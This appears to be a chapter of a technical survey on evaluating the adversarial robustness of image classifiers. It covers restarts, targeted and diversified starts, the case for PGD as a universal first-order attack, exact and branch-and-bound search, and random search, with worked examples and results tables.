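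## Random starts and restarts

Whichever loss an attack uses, its starting point can determine which of several local maxima it reaches. More random starts help a lot on some images and hardly at all on others, and changing the target class between runs often helps more.

### Starts, restarts and counting

Under an L∞ limit, PGD's random start usually adds to each pixel an amount drawn uniformly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. A restart is another complete run of the attack. A second run with nothing changed would repeat the first, so restarts are useful only if something differs between runs, such as the starting point, the loss or the target class.

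An image normally counts as broken if any run breaks it, because one adversarial example is enough to show that the classifier is vulnerable on that image. Averaging success over runs gives a lower figure. If two runs each break 50 of 100 images, with 40 in common, the average is 50, but 60 images are broken. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares two designs for image networks, first reported averages over runs, then results from attacking each image again from three random starts. Attack success rose, but the comparison between the designs came out the same.

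Papers use "restart" loosely. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses "PGD-10×5" to mean five runs with each of two step sizes, ten in total, plus a one-step attack. Croce and Hein describe APGD as restarting from its best point when it halves the step size, but this happens within a single run and doesn't add a new starting point.

The any-run rule fails for classifiers that add randomness to their calculations. Suppose such a classifier gets an unaltered image wrong 2% of the time. After 100 evaluations, the chance of at least one error is 87%. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by using the same fixed set of random draws for every attack on an image. For each image, Croce and Hein instead use the attack that does best on average over five evaluations.

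### How success grows with the number of runs

Suppose one run from a random start breaks a given image with probability $q$. It fails with probability $1-q$, and $R$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-q)^R$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1 - (1-q)^R.$$

The two-pixel loss $f(a,b) = a + b(0.6 - 2a)$ shows what determines $q$. Suppose the classifier is wrong only where $f$ exceeds 2. The loss is 2.4 at the corner $(1,-1)$ and 1.6 at the lower peak, $(-1,1)$, so a run must end at the first corner to succeed. The gradient is $(1-2b,\; 0.6-2a)$. Small sign steps therefore raise $a$ while $b$ is below 0.5 and lower it while $b$ is above 0.5. They raise $b$ while $a$ is below 0.3 and lower it while $a$ is above 0.3. This leaves four cases:

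- If $a > 0.3$ and $b < 0.5$, then $a$ rises and $b$ falls until the run reaches $(1,-1)$.
- If $a < 0.3$ and $b > 0.5$, the pixels move the other way and the run ends at $(-1,1)$.
- If both are below these values, both rise at the same speed. The run ends at $(1,-1)$ if $a$ reaches 0.3 before $b$ reaches 0.5, which requires $0.3 - a < 0.5 - b$, or $b < a + 0.2$.
- If both are above, both fall. The run ends at $(1,-1)$ if $b$ reaches 0.5 first, which requires $b - 0.5 < a - 0.3$. This is again $b < a + 0.2$.

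The line $b = a + 0.2$ divides the square into two regions of attraction, sets of starting points that lead to the same peak. The part above the line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1.8 and an area of 1.62. The square has an area of 4, so 40.5% of uniform starts end at $(-1,1)$ and 59.5% at $(1,-1)$. With $q = 0.595$, the probability that all five runs fail is $0.405^5$, or about 1.1%.

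The original image, $(0,0)$, lies below the line, so a single run from there always succeeds. For this image, a random start makes a single run less likely to succeed, and its only advantage is that it makes restarts useful.

The value of $q$ also depends on the attack's settings. With plain sign steps of size 2 (the full width of the square), a run that starts in the third or fourth case alternates between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ forever. Only 26% of starts then lead to $(1,-1)$, and five runs all fail about 22% of the time.

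Real images differ greatly in $q$. It is near 1 if high-loss regions attract almost every start, close to 0 if they attract very few, and exactly 0 if the image has no adversarial example. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right without an attack, and 40 of these are truly robust. The other 60 fall into three groups, and the table gives the number that the attack breaks on average:

| Runs | 40 images with $q=0.9$ | 10 images with $q=0.2$ | 10 images with $q=0.01$ | Measured robust accuracy |
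|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 61.9% |
| 5 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 52.8% |
| 20 | 40.0 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 48.3% |
| 100 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 43.7% |

Each extra run lowers accuracy by about 2.3 points between one run and five, but by only 0.06 points between 20 and 100. By then the easy images are already broken, and most of the rest have a low $q$ or are robust. Accuracy seems to level off well above the true value of 40%.

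Repeated failure is also weak evidence that a single image is robust. If each run succeeds with probability $q = 0.14$, 20 runs will all fail about 5% of the time. Even the 100,000 runs per image in one experiment by Mądry and colleagues would have about a 5% chance of missing a peak that each run finds with probability $q = 0.00003$.

### More steps or more runs

Mądry and colleagues varied both numbers on their adversarially trained MNIST network, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

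| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using 20 runs instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40-step runs and 2.5 points with 100-step runs. Lengthening the runs from 40 to 100 steps lowered it by only 1.4 points with one run and 1.1 points with 20, but took 2.5 times as much computation rather than the 20 times that restarts took. The network's accuracy without an attack was 98.8%, so a single 40-step run broke 5.6% of all images, two-thirds of the 8.4% that 20 such runs broke. Restarts helped almost as much at 100 steps as at 40, so the short reach of the 40-step runs can't be the main reason they helped.

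During training, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack once from a new random start each time an image came up, so the restarts were in effect spread over the epochs.

On CIFAR-10, restarts can reveal weaknesses that extra steps miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reported 57.4% accuracy for an adversarially trained network, and a single 100-step run lowered it only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so sampling error may account for part of the drop. AutoAttack later reduced accuracy to 54.92% on the full test set.

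A small number of restarts often makes little difference. Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD each time it entered a loop, which allowed about 14 runs within 500 steps on one CIFAR-10 network and about 11 on another, but accuracy fell by only 0.27 points on each. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, PGD-10 ranked 20 networks in almost the same order with one restart as with five, with a rank correlation above 0.97.

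Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the optimizer, loss and step size with a single run, then adding as many restarts as the available computation allows. They also found that more random starts barely helped on some networks, and changed the loss between runs instead.

### One run for each wrong class

Each run of the MultiTargeted attack targets one wrong class $t$ and maximizes $z_t - z_y$, the logit of that class minus the logit of the true class. Trying every target takes nine runs with ten classes but 999 on ImageNet, so the attack can be limited to the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits.

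A one-dimensional example shows the advantage. Let class 0 be the true class, let the attacker change the input by $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and let

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.6 + 0.5\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.6 - 0.8\delta.$$

The margin loss is the larger of the two, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at $\delta = 0$. A run that starts to the right of this point climbs to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is −0.1 and the classifier is still correct. A run that starts to the left climbs to $\delta = -1$, where the loss is 0.2 and the classifier is wrong. Each run succeeds half the time, so at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one run for each wrong class. The run for class 2 moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds. In a more extreme example by Gowal and colleagues, the lowest point of the V is near the left edge, and at least one of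 two ordinary runs succeeds only 25% of the time.

They then generated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. When an adversarial example existed, two ordinary runs found one 96.16% of the time. The runs always succeeded if both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time if just one was. Robust classifiers should have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary restarts are least reliable on the networks where an accurate test matters most.

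Gowal and colleagues proved that if a network's logits are linear throughout a convex threat set, MultiTargeted finds the best possible attack within $C-1$ runs. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) The proof rests on two facts. The first is that one can take the maximum over classes and the maximum over inputs in either order:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \max_{t \ne y} (z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} (z_t - z_y).$$

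The left side is the highest margin loss in the threat set, and the right side is the best result over all the targeted problems. The equality holds for any network. Second, if the logits are linear, so is each $z_t - z_y$, and any local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global maximum. Gradient ascent therefore solves each targeted problem from any start. The margin loss is a maximum of several linear functions, so it can have a separate local maximum for each class, as in the V.

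Both earlier toy examples in which the loss led the attack toward the wrong class were linear, so MultiTargeted would solve them. Under an L∞ limit, one FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$ per class would be enough, since the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. Real networks are nonlinear, so each targeted problem can have several local maxima, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Why it wins on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST

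Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with PGD at equal computation, giving each attack 180 runs of 1,000 steps. They tuned PGD for each network but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had 44.51% accuracy under PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had 53.70% and 53.07%. In a separate test on four CIFAR-10 networks, PGD stopped improving as they added restarts, and one MultiTargeted run per class did better than hundreds of PGD runs.

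On MNIST, the result depended on the network. The last column gives MultiTargeted nine times as much computation:

| MNIST network | PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal's, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal's, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The proposed explanation is curvature. To measure it, Gowal and colleagues computed each logit's gradient at 100 random points around an image and collected the gradients in a matrix. If a logit is linear, these gradients are identical, so the matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear by this measure than the MNIST networks, and the small MNIST network was closer than the two larger ones. MNIST's perturbation limit of 0.3 also covers a much larger region than CIFAR-10's, so a network can curve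 more within it.

Splitting 180 runs among nine target classes leaves only 20 starts for each. That is plenty if each targeted problem has one peak, but on a curved network it may be better to use all 180 starts on one loss. The two-pixel loss is an extreme case, because if $f - 2$ is the margin of the only wrong class, targeted and untargeted attacks are identical and only a different starting point can help.

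The choice can also affect how models compare. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. This denoising network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Both had been trained against attacks with random target classes. That training may have left the denoising network with fewer reachable wrong classes, a situation in which ordinary restarts do badly.

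Croce and Hein found a similar split between datasets with their DLR loss. They compared five runs of untargeted APGD with one targeted run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The median difference over all 36 was about 2.5 points, and the largest was 12.5. On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse on six of nine networks, by up to 1.4 points, despite nearly twice as many runs. The extra runs make the comparison somewhat unfair on the other datasets, but four more random starts would rarely gain 2.5 points.

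### Starts that spread out the logits

Uniform random starts differ in almost every pixel, but random noise barely moves the logits, so the network may treat them as nearly the same image. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starting points that differ in their logits instead. For each run, their method does the following:

1. Pick a random point in the threat set.
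2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, which gives a vector $w$.
3. Take two sign steps of size $\varepsilon$ that raise the weighted sum of the logits, $w^\top f_\theta(x)$, projecting back to the threat set after each step.
4. Run PGD from the resulting point.

For example, with three classes and $w = (-0.9, 0.7, 0.1)$, the two steps lower the first logit and raise the second. If the weights are −1 for the true class, 1 for one wrong class and 0 for the rest, these steps maximize the same quantity as MultiTargeted. Most random directions mix several classes, and some raise the true class's logit.

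Tashiro and colleagues measured the distance between the logits of different starting points on a robust CIFAR-10 network. The distance averaged 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for their diversified starts. Two ordinary PGD steps from each uniform start raised the average only to 0.43, so the larger spread of the diversified starts comes from their random directions, not the extra gradient steps.

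With 20 runs of each and the two preliminary steps counted in the budget, switching from uniform to diversified starts lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on Mądry's MNIST network. A single diversified start was sometimes worse than a uniform one, because a random direction can lead the attack to a poor local maximum, but with many starts at least one direction is likely to be useful. A tuned version matched MultiTargeted's result on the CIFAR-10 network with 3,000 steps per image, where MultiTargeted had used 180,000.

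The difference was larger on some other CIFAR-10 defenses. This table gives the accuracy of six of them at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Defense | 1 uniform start | 20 uniform starts | 20 diversified starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| 2 | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| 3 | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| 4 | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| 5 | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| 6 | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

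On five of the six defenses, the 19 extra uniform starts lowered accuracy by less than a point, which could easily have been mistaken for convergence. Diversified starts lowered it by another 0.8 to 17 points. They also changed the ranking: the top defense fell to second place and the third fell to last. A stable ranking under additional uniform starts is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is correct.

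### Learning where to start

Some attacks use earlier runs to choose later starts. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also by Croce and Hein, presents an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The attack draws each new start from a sphere around the original image whose radius is half the size of the smallest successful change so far.

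Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, also learn from other images. They recorded which of Tashiro's random directions led to adversarial examples on 11 networks and found a consistent bias on each. On many networks, the successful directions lowered the true class's logit and raised the logit of the class finally predicted. On others, they first raised the true class's logit, which Liu and colleagues suspect is a sign of gradient masking. Their attack's first run uses random directions, and later runs favor the signs that worked for these two logits. Reversing these signs raised two networks' accuracy under attack by 13 and 15 points compared with random directions, so the direction of the start matters on some defenses.

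They also stop attacking the images with the lowest loss, dropping about 10% more at each restart, and use the saved steps on the rest. Dropped images count as robust, so the measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The following results are for four CIFAR-10 networks, labeled by training method. Each attack used the margin loss and a nominal budget of five runs of 100 steps:

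| Attack | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image | 60.77% | 54.38% | 51.74% | 55.00% |
| Uniform starts | 60.65% | 54.29% | 51.50% | 52.98% |
| Three target classes | 60.51% | 54.08% | 51.59% | 50.92% |
| Diversified starts | 59.74% | 53.49% | 51.13% | 38.56% |
| Learned starts | 59.61% | 53.37% | 51.08% | 38.08% |
| Learned starts, hard images dropped | 59.51% | 53.23% | 51.04% | 36.72% |

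Five runs from the original image should be identical, so the first row is in effect a single run. On the first three networks, replacing it with five uniform starts gained at most 0.24 points. Diversified starts gained another 0.37 to 0.91 points, and learning the directions added little more. The targeted attack did poorly by comparison, but it tried only three of the nine wrong classes. In a larger test on nearly 50 networks, the full method gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every network, by about 0.1 points on most, and used roughly a tenth as many forward passes on average.

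More recent work tries to get the same variety without restarts. Yamamura and colleagues present their conjugate-gradient attack as an alternative to MultiTargeted and diversified starts, because it moves between wrong classes within one run. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) chooses the target during the run, in attacks that can query a model but not access its gradients. The attack runs untargeted for a few iterations, then targets the highest-scoring wrong class for the rest of the run. Choosing the target at random made the attack much worse. The method helped attacks that only lower the true class's probability, but it didn't improve attacks with the margin loss, which already tracks the highest-scoring wrong class.

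Targeting only one class saves queries, but it loses the protection against a misleading runner-up that MultiTargeted gets by trying every class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested 12 combinations of network and perturbation limit and found that adding any of their untargeted versions to targeted APGD lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.2 points.

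## Is PGD the strongest attack that uses only gradients?

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary in the paper that made it standard, meaning that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If this is right, a network that resists PGD also resists every other practical attack.

### The argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. PGD runs from many random starting points end at different local maxima with similar losses.
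2. If the threat set contains much higher maxima, methods that follow gradients rarely find them.
3. Attackers in practice rely on gradients, because researchers solve nearly all large optimization problems in machine learning that way.

The central step in Mądry and colleagues' argument is a conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD." They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist.

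Mądry and colleagues compared limiting the attacker to gradients with a limit used in cryptography. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so the assumption restricts the security claim to feasible attacks. They limited the attacker to gradients rather than to a certain amount of computing time because nobody yet understood how hard these optimization problems are.

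The comparison with cryptography is loose because a time limit allows any algorithm that finishes within it, while a limit to gradients allows only one family of methods, and a real attacker can use another. Cryptographers also often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could solve a well-studied hard problem. PGD has no such proof, and the evidence for it is that extensive searches found nothing better.

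As further support, Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks against other attacks. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 94.0% under 40 steps with the margin loss. A targeted attack with the same number of steps was slightly stronger than PGD, leaving 92.7%. But the margin-loss attack was itself PGD with a different loss, and the remaining attacks used FGSM or images computed on other networks. These tests therefore provide little evidence about attacks that search in a different way.

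### The evidence from restarts

The main evidence comes from five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and continued each run until the loss leveled off. In every case the final losses formed a tight cluster with no outliers.

The endpoints of two runs were usually about as far apart as two random points in the threat set would be on average, and the angle between the two perturbations was close to 90°.

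On their own, these measurements are weak evidence of separate maxima, because random starts can produce the same pattern. Suppose the loss depends on only 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. Every run would then push those 100 values to the same limits and leave the others where they started. Two of the resulting perturbations would typically be about 85° apart, and the distance between them would be 98% of the distance between two random points, even though both runs had found the same maximum.

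Another measurement rules out this simple explanation. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss fell by a constant factor in the middle and rose again toward the other end, whereas in the example with 100 relevant values it would have stayed the same. The real endpoints were therefore separate peaks, although the loss between them was still well above its value at a random point.

### What convergence theory covers

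Experiments can't show that PGD always reaches a local maximum. For a simple enough network, though, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that PGD with raw gradient steps under an L2 limit very probably gets close to one. With step size $\eta$, it gets within a distance of order $\sqrt{\eta}$ after a number of steps of order $1/\eta^2$.

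In the proof, the gradient doesn't vanish inside the L2 ball, so each step raises the loss until the attack reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points (points where the gradient is zero but the loss is at neither a maximum nor a minimum), so the attack doesn't get stuck there.

The theorem applies to two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and a squared-error loss. Their weights must be random, as they are before training. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as $d^{5/2}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d^{5/2}$ is about 520 million, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The limit $\varepsilon$ must also be small.

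This supports the assumption that PGD's endpoints are local maxima, but it doesn't show that they are the highest ones. It also doesn't cover trained networks or sign steps. Deng and colleagues argue that scaling the inputs down makes the local maxima more concentrated, which might partly explain the similar losses in the restart experiments.

### Training on one maximum among many

To justify training on PGD's examples, Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss in the threat set for weights $\theta$. The theorem gives its rate of change when the weights move in a direction $h$:

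$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x^*} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x^*), y),$$

where the maximum runs over all the images $x^*$ that reach the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues took $h$ to be the weight gradient at one of these images. The formula shows that moving along $h$ raises the worst-case loss, and they concluded that moving along $-h$ must lower it.

This conclusion is correct if only one image reaches the highest loss, but it can fail if several do. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a training step on an optimal adversarial example raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

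An example with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how this happens. Suppose two altered versions of an image have losses of $1 + 2u + v$ and $1 - u + v$. At $u = v = 0$ both losses are 1, and the weight gradient for the first version is $(2, 1)$. A step of size $t$ against this gradient lowers the first loss to $1 - 5t$ but raises the second to $1 + t$. The worst-case loss therefore rises, no matter how small the step is.

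Exact ties are probably rare in practice, but near ties can have the same effect at ordinary step sizes. If the second loss starts at 0.98, a step with $t = 0.1$ raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.08. In the restart experiments, many separate maxima had nearly equal losses, so near ties are likely. This evidence that PGD is a strong attack therefore also casts doubt on this justification for training with it.

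Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that uses several adversarial examples at once. The method looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts it to text classifiers. In the two-weight case, one-third of the first gradient plus two-thirds of the second equals $(0, 1)$, and a step against this direction lowers both losses equally.

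On CIFAR-10, the method made robustness rise faster early in training. But PGD training still worked better on networks with two very common components: ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this. The flaw in the proof doesn't show that PGD training fails.

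PGD isn't guaranteed to find the true maximizer, which leaves another gap in the theory. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that the weight gradient at a local maximum below the global one can be zero even when training could still lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had argued that a training step at PGD's maximum still makes progress against a weaker attacker, one confined to a region where that maximum is the highest. This is true, but it gives no guarantee over the full threat set.

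These objections concern PGD as a training method. They don't affect its use as a test, because an adversarial example counts regardless of how the attack found it.

### What 100,000 runs can miss

The 100,000 runs suggest that a random start leads to a much higher maximum fewer than about 3 times in 100,000, but such a maximum could still exist.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a region that is wide in every coordinate can be hard to hit at random. A box one-tenth as wide as the threat set in each of 3,072 coordinates fills $10^{-3072}$ of the set's volume. A box covering 99.6% of the width in every coordinate would still contain only about one random start in 220,000.

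These figures don't prove that PGD misses anything, because a peak's region of attraction can be much larger than the peak itself. For example, if the loss is linear, its maximum under an L∞ limit can be a single corner with no volume, yet every run reaches it. Whether PGD finds a peak depends on whether the gradients outside the peak lead toward it.

They can lead away from it, as in this artificial network with ten ReLUs. Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{10}$ be the changes to ten pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

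$$M = -5.8 + \sum_{i=1}^{10} \big[\, 0.2\,\delta_i + 4\max(0,\; -\delta_i - 0.8) \,\big].$$

The classifier is wrong when $M$ is positive. Each pixel contributes 0.2 to the sum at $\delta_i = 1$ and 0.6 at $\delta_i = -1$. The attack succeeds with all ten pixels at −1, where the margin is 0.2, but fails if one of them is at 1 instead, because the margin drops to −0.2.

PGD almost never reaches the corner where the attack succeeds. Whenever $\delta_i$ is above −0.8, its ReLU outputs 0 and the margin's slope is 0.2, so PGD raises that pixel to 1. A pixel moves to −1 only if it starts below −0.8, in the lowest tenth of its range. All ten pixels start there in about one of every ten billion random starts, and changing the step size doesn't help.

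After 100,000 runs, about 93% of the final margins would be between −3.8 and −3.0. The highest would almost certainly be −1.4 or −1.0, and every run would leave the classifier correct. The results would look like strong evidence of robustness, even though an adversarial example exists.

PGD runs that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they change the predicted label, because a correct and an incorrect prediction can have the same cross-entropy. On Mądry's MNIST network, extra restarts caused more images to be misclassified, even though the final losses were tightly clustered.

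*Geometry Is Not Robustness* also argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but it compares losses and accuracies measured at different perturbation limits. Two adversarially trained networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, had mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440 after 20 steps of PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24% against attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but 72.98% and 75.26% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The study therefore doesn't show that networks with similar losses can differ greatly in robustness at the same limit. It also tested only one small architecture.

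### Searching a network exactly

An exact search can find maxima that gradients lead away from. A ReLU network is linear once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, so the worst change within each on–off pattern is easy to compute. The ten-pixel network has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, so solving one linear problem per pattern is certain to find the adversarial example.

The mixed-integer programs of Tjeng and colleagues work this way. They give each ReLU a variable that is 0 or 1 and let a solver search the patterns, skipping any it can rule out. The search is feasible because most ReLUs can't switch within a small threat set. One MNIST network had 4,804 ReLUs, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ only about 121 could switch for a typical image. The method took 3.5 seconds per image on that network. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had about 546 ReLUs that could switch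 and took 136 seconds, and the solver ran out of time on some images.

In their exact answers for one MNIST architecture, given earlier, PGD's overestimate grew with $\varepsilon$. On a smaller, adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD left 90.97% accuracy, while the true robust accuracy was 90.26%.

Tjeng and colleagues attribute the missed examples to small regions of attraction, meaning that few starting points lead PGD to an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the threat set, only a small part of the set is likely to contain adversarial examples, so fewer starting points succeed. They note that someone could exploit this by training a network whose nearest adversarial examples lie just inside the edge, so that it looks robust to PGD but is still vulnerable.

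Exact search can also improve on a gradient attack without covering every linear region of a network. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) searched a selection of these regions for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Their attack beat Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based method, then considered the best for this purpose, in 17 of 18 experiments, with a relative improvement of at most 9%.

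Croce and Hein's later work on AutoAttack included an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its measured accuracy was 94.88% under the gradient attacks and 93.96% under all the attacks together. The true robust accuracy is between 93.32% and 93.96%, so the gradient attacks overestimated it by 0.92 to 1.56 points.

These results are consistent with the conjecture that gradient attackers rarely find better maxima, but they show that such maxima exist and that other methods can find them. The premise that attackers have to rely on gradients is therefore false, at least for networks small enough for an exact search.

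### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, the method behind most such searches, rules out many on–off patterns at once instead of checking each one. In the ten-pixel network, suppose we turn the first ReLU off. That pixel then contributes at most 0.2 and the other nine at most 0.6 each, so the margin can't exceed −0.2. This calculation rules out all 512 patterns in which the first ReLU is off. Turning it on leaves an upper bound of 0.2, so the search continues there and splits on the second ReLU. After ten such splits, the search reaches the adversarial example.

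Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, used this idea on images that had resisted very strong attacks. To select these images, they first ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, one that targets each wrong class and one with diversified starts, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then tried to prove that the remaining images were robust. They counted an image as hard if every attack and every proof failed.

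Their attack searches in two directions at once:

- It starts with no ReLUs fixed and fixes several at a time. A graphics processor computes bounds for thousands of cases in parallel, and the search continues from the most promising ones.
- It also starts from PGD's near misses, images that almost fool the network. It keeps the ReLU states on which most near misses agree, frees the others, and lets a mixed-integer solver search the combinations.

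This table gives the results for all 10,000 test images of each dataset. The lower bound in the last column comes from the certified images, and the upper bound from the images that no listed attack has broken.

| Network | Broken by the earlier attacks | Hard images | Broken by branch and bound | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, ε = 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 81.71–81.98% |
| MNIST B, ε = 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 67.46–73.30% |
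| CIFAR-10 C, ε = 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 47.48–48.96% |
| CIFAR-10 D, ε = 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 49.65–52.29% |
| CIFAR-10 E, ε = 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 44.35–53.43% |
| CIFAR-10 F, ε = 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 9.00–20.81% |

Branch and bound broke 88 of the 3,200 hard images. The new examples lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.32 points on any network, so the earlier attacks had already found nearly all the known adversarial examples. But most of the hard images remain undecided, so it's unknown how many adversarial examples all of these attacks missed. On network F, true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 9% to 21%.

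The new attack also depends partly on gradients. When Zhang and colleagues removed the search around PGD's near misses, it broke only 10 hard images on network B instead of 32. It is slow too, averaging 36 to 167 seconds on the images it broke, and the researchers don't recommend it for large vision models.

The same study offers good evidence that more computation can close the gap between PGD and exact search. It includes two certified CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues had tested three years earlier with a weaker PGD attack:

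| CIFAR-10 network | Tjeng's PGD attack | Stronger attacks | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ε = 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.15% | 50.15% |
| Larger, ε = 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.44% | 22.43–22.44% |

On the small network, the stronger attacks found an adversarial example for every image that had one. On the larger network, they left at most one image undecided. These attacks include AutoAttack, which has one component that doesn't use gradients, so PGD alone might not have found every example. Both networks were also trained to be easy to certify, and the same attacks missed examples on the adversarially trained networks in the previous table.

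Verification researchers now often combine the two approaches. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs 40 steps of PGD before starting branch and bound, then keeps attacking during the search, with randomly chosen step sizes and momentum. It counts an image as robust to attack only if all of these attempts fail.

### Random search

Random search is a more practical challenge to PGD because it doesn't need the network's weights. In its simplest form, it makes a random change to the input, computes the loss and keeps the change if the loss has risen.

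Random search works very well on the ten-pixel network. It starts with every pixel at 1, then repeatedly picks a random pixel and sets it to 1 or −1 at random. Each move to −1 raises the margin by 0.4, so the search keeps it. It takes about 59 tries on average to bring all ten pixels to −1 and fool the classifier, while PGD would need about ten billion random starts. Random search succeeds because it compares the two ends of each pixel's range, whereas the gradient gives only the slope at the current point.

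*Square Attack* (2019), the one component of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, applies random search to images by changing one randomly placed square of pixels at a time. In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests, it lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.56%, while APGD lowered it to 90.57%. It also beat the gradient attacks on all nine MNIST networks in those tests.

The structure of Mądry's network suggests a reason. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer had learned to apply thresholds to pixel values. If a filter's threshold is 0.2, a blank pixel at 0 produces an output of 0 and has a gradient of exactly 0 through that filter, even though the attacker can change the output by raising the pixel to 0.3. PGD gets no signal to raise the pixel unless the random start has already put it above the threshold, which happens for about one blank pixel in six. A random square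 can push many pixels past the threshold at once. Nobody seems to have tested whether this accounts for the difference between the two attacks.

Square Attack's success counts against the argument that PGD is universal. Mądry and colleagues treated attackers without gradients as weaker, and their MNIST network did keep more than 95% accuracy against the best adversarial images computed on other networks. But Square Attack is a random search that uses only loss values, which an attacker with access to gradients also has. That attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a random search too, so using less information doesn't make an attack weaker in practice.

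PGD can catch up with Square Attack when it gets enough restarts. With 180 runs of 1,000 steps each, Gowal and colleagues lowered the same MNIST network's accuracy to 88.49%, slightly below Square Attack's figure. *Square Attack* reports that, on other networks that are difficult for PGD, its attack was competitive with PGD with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

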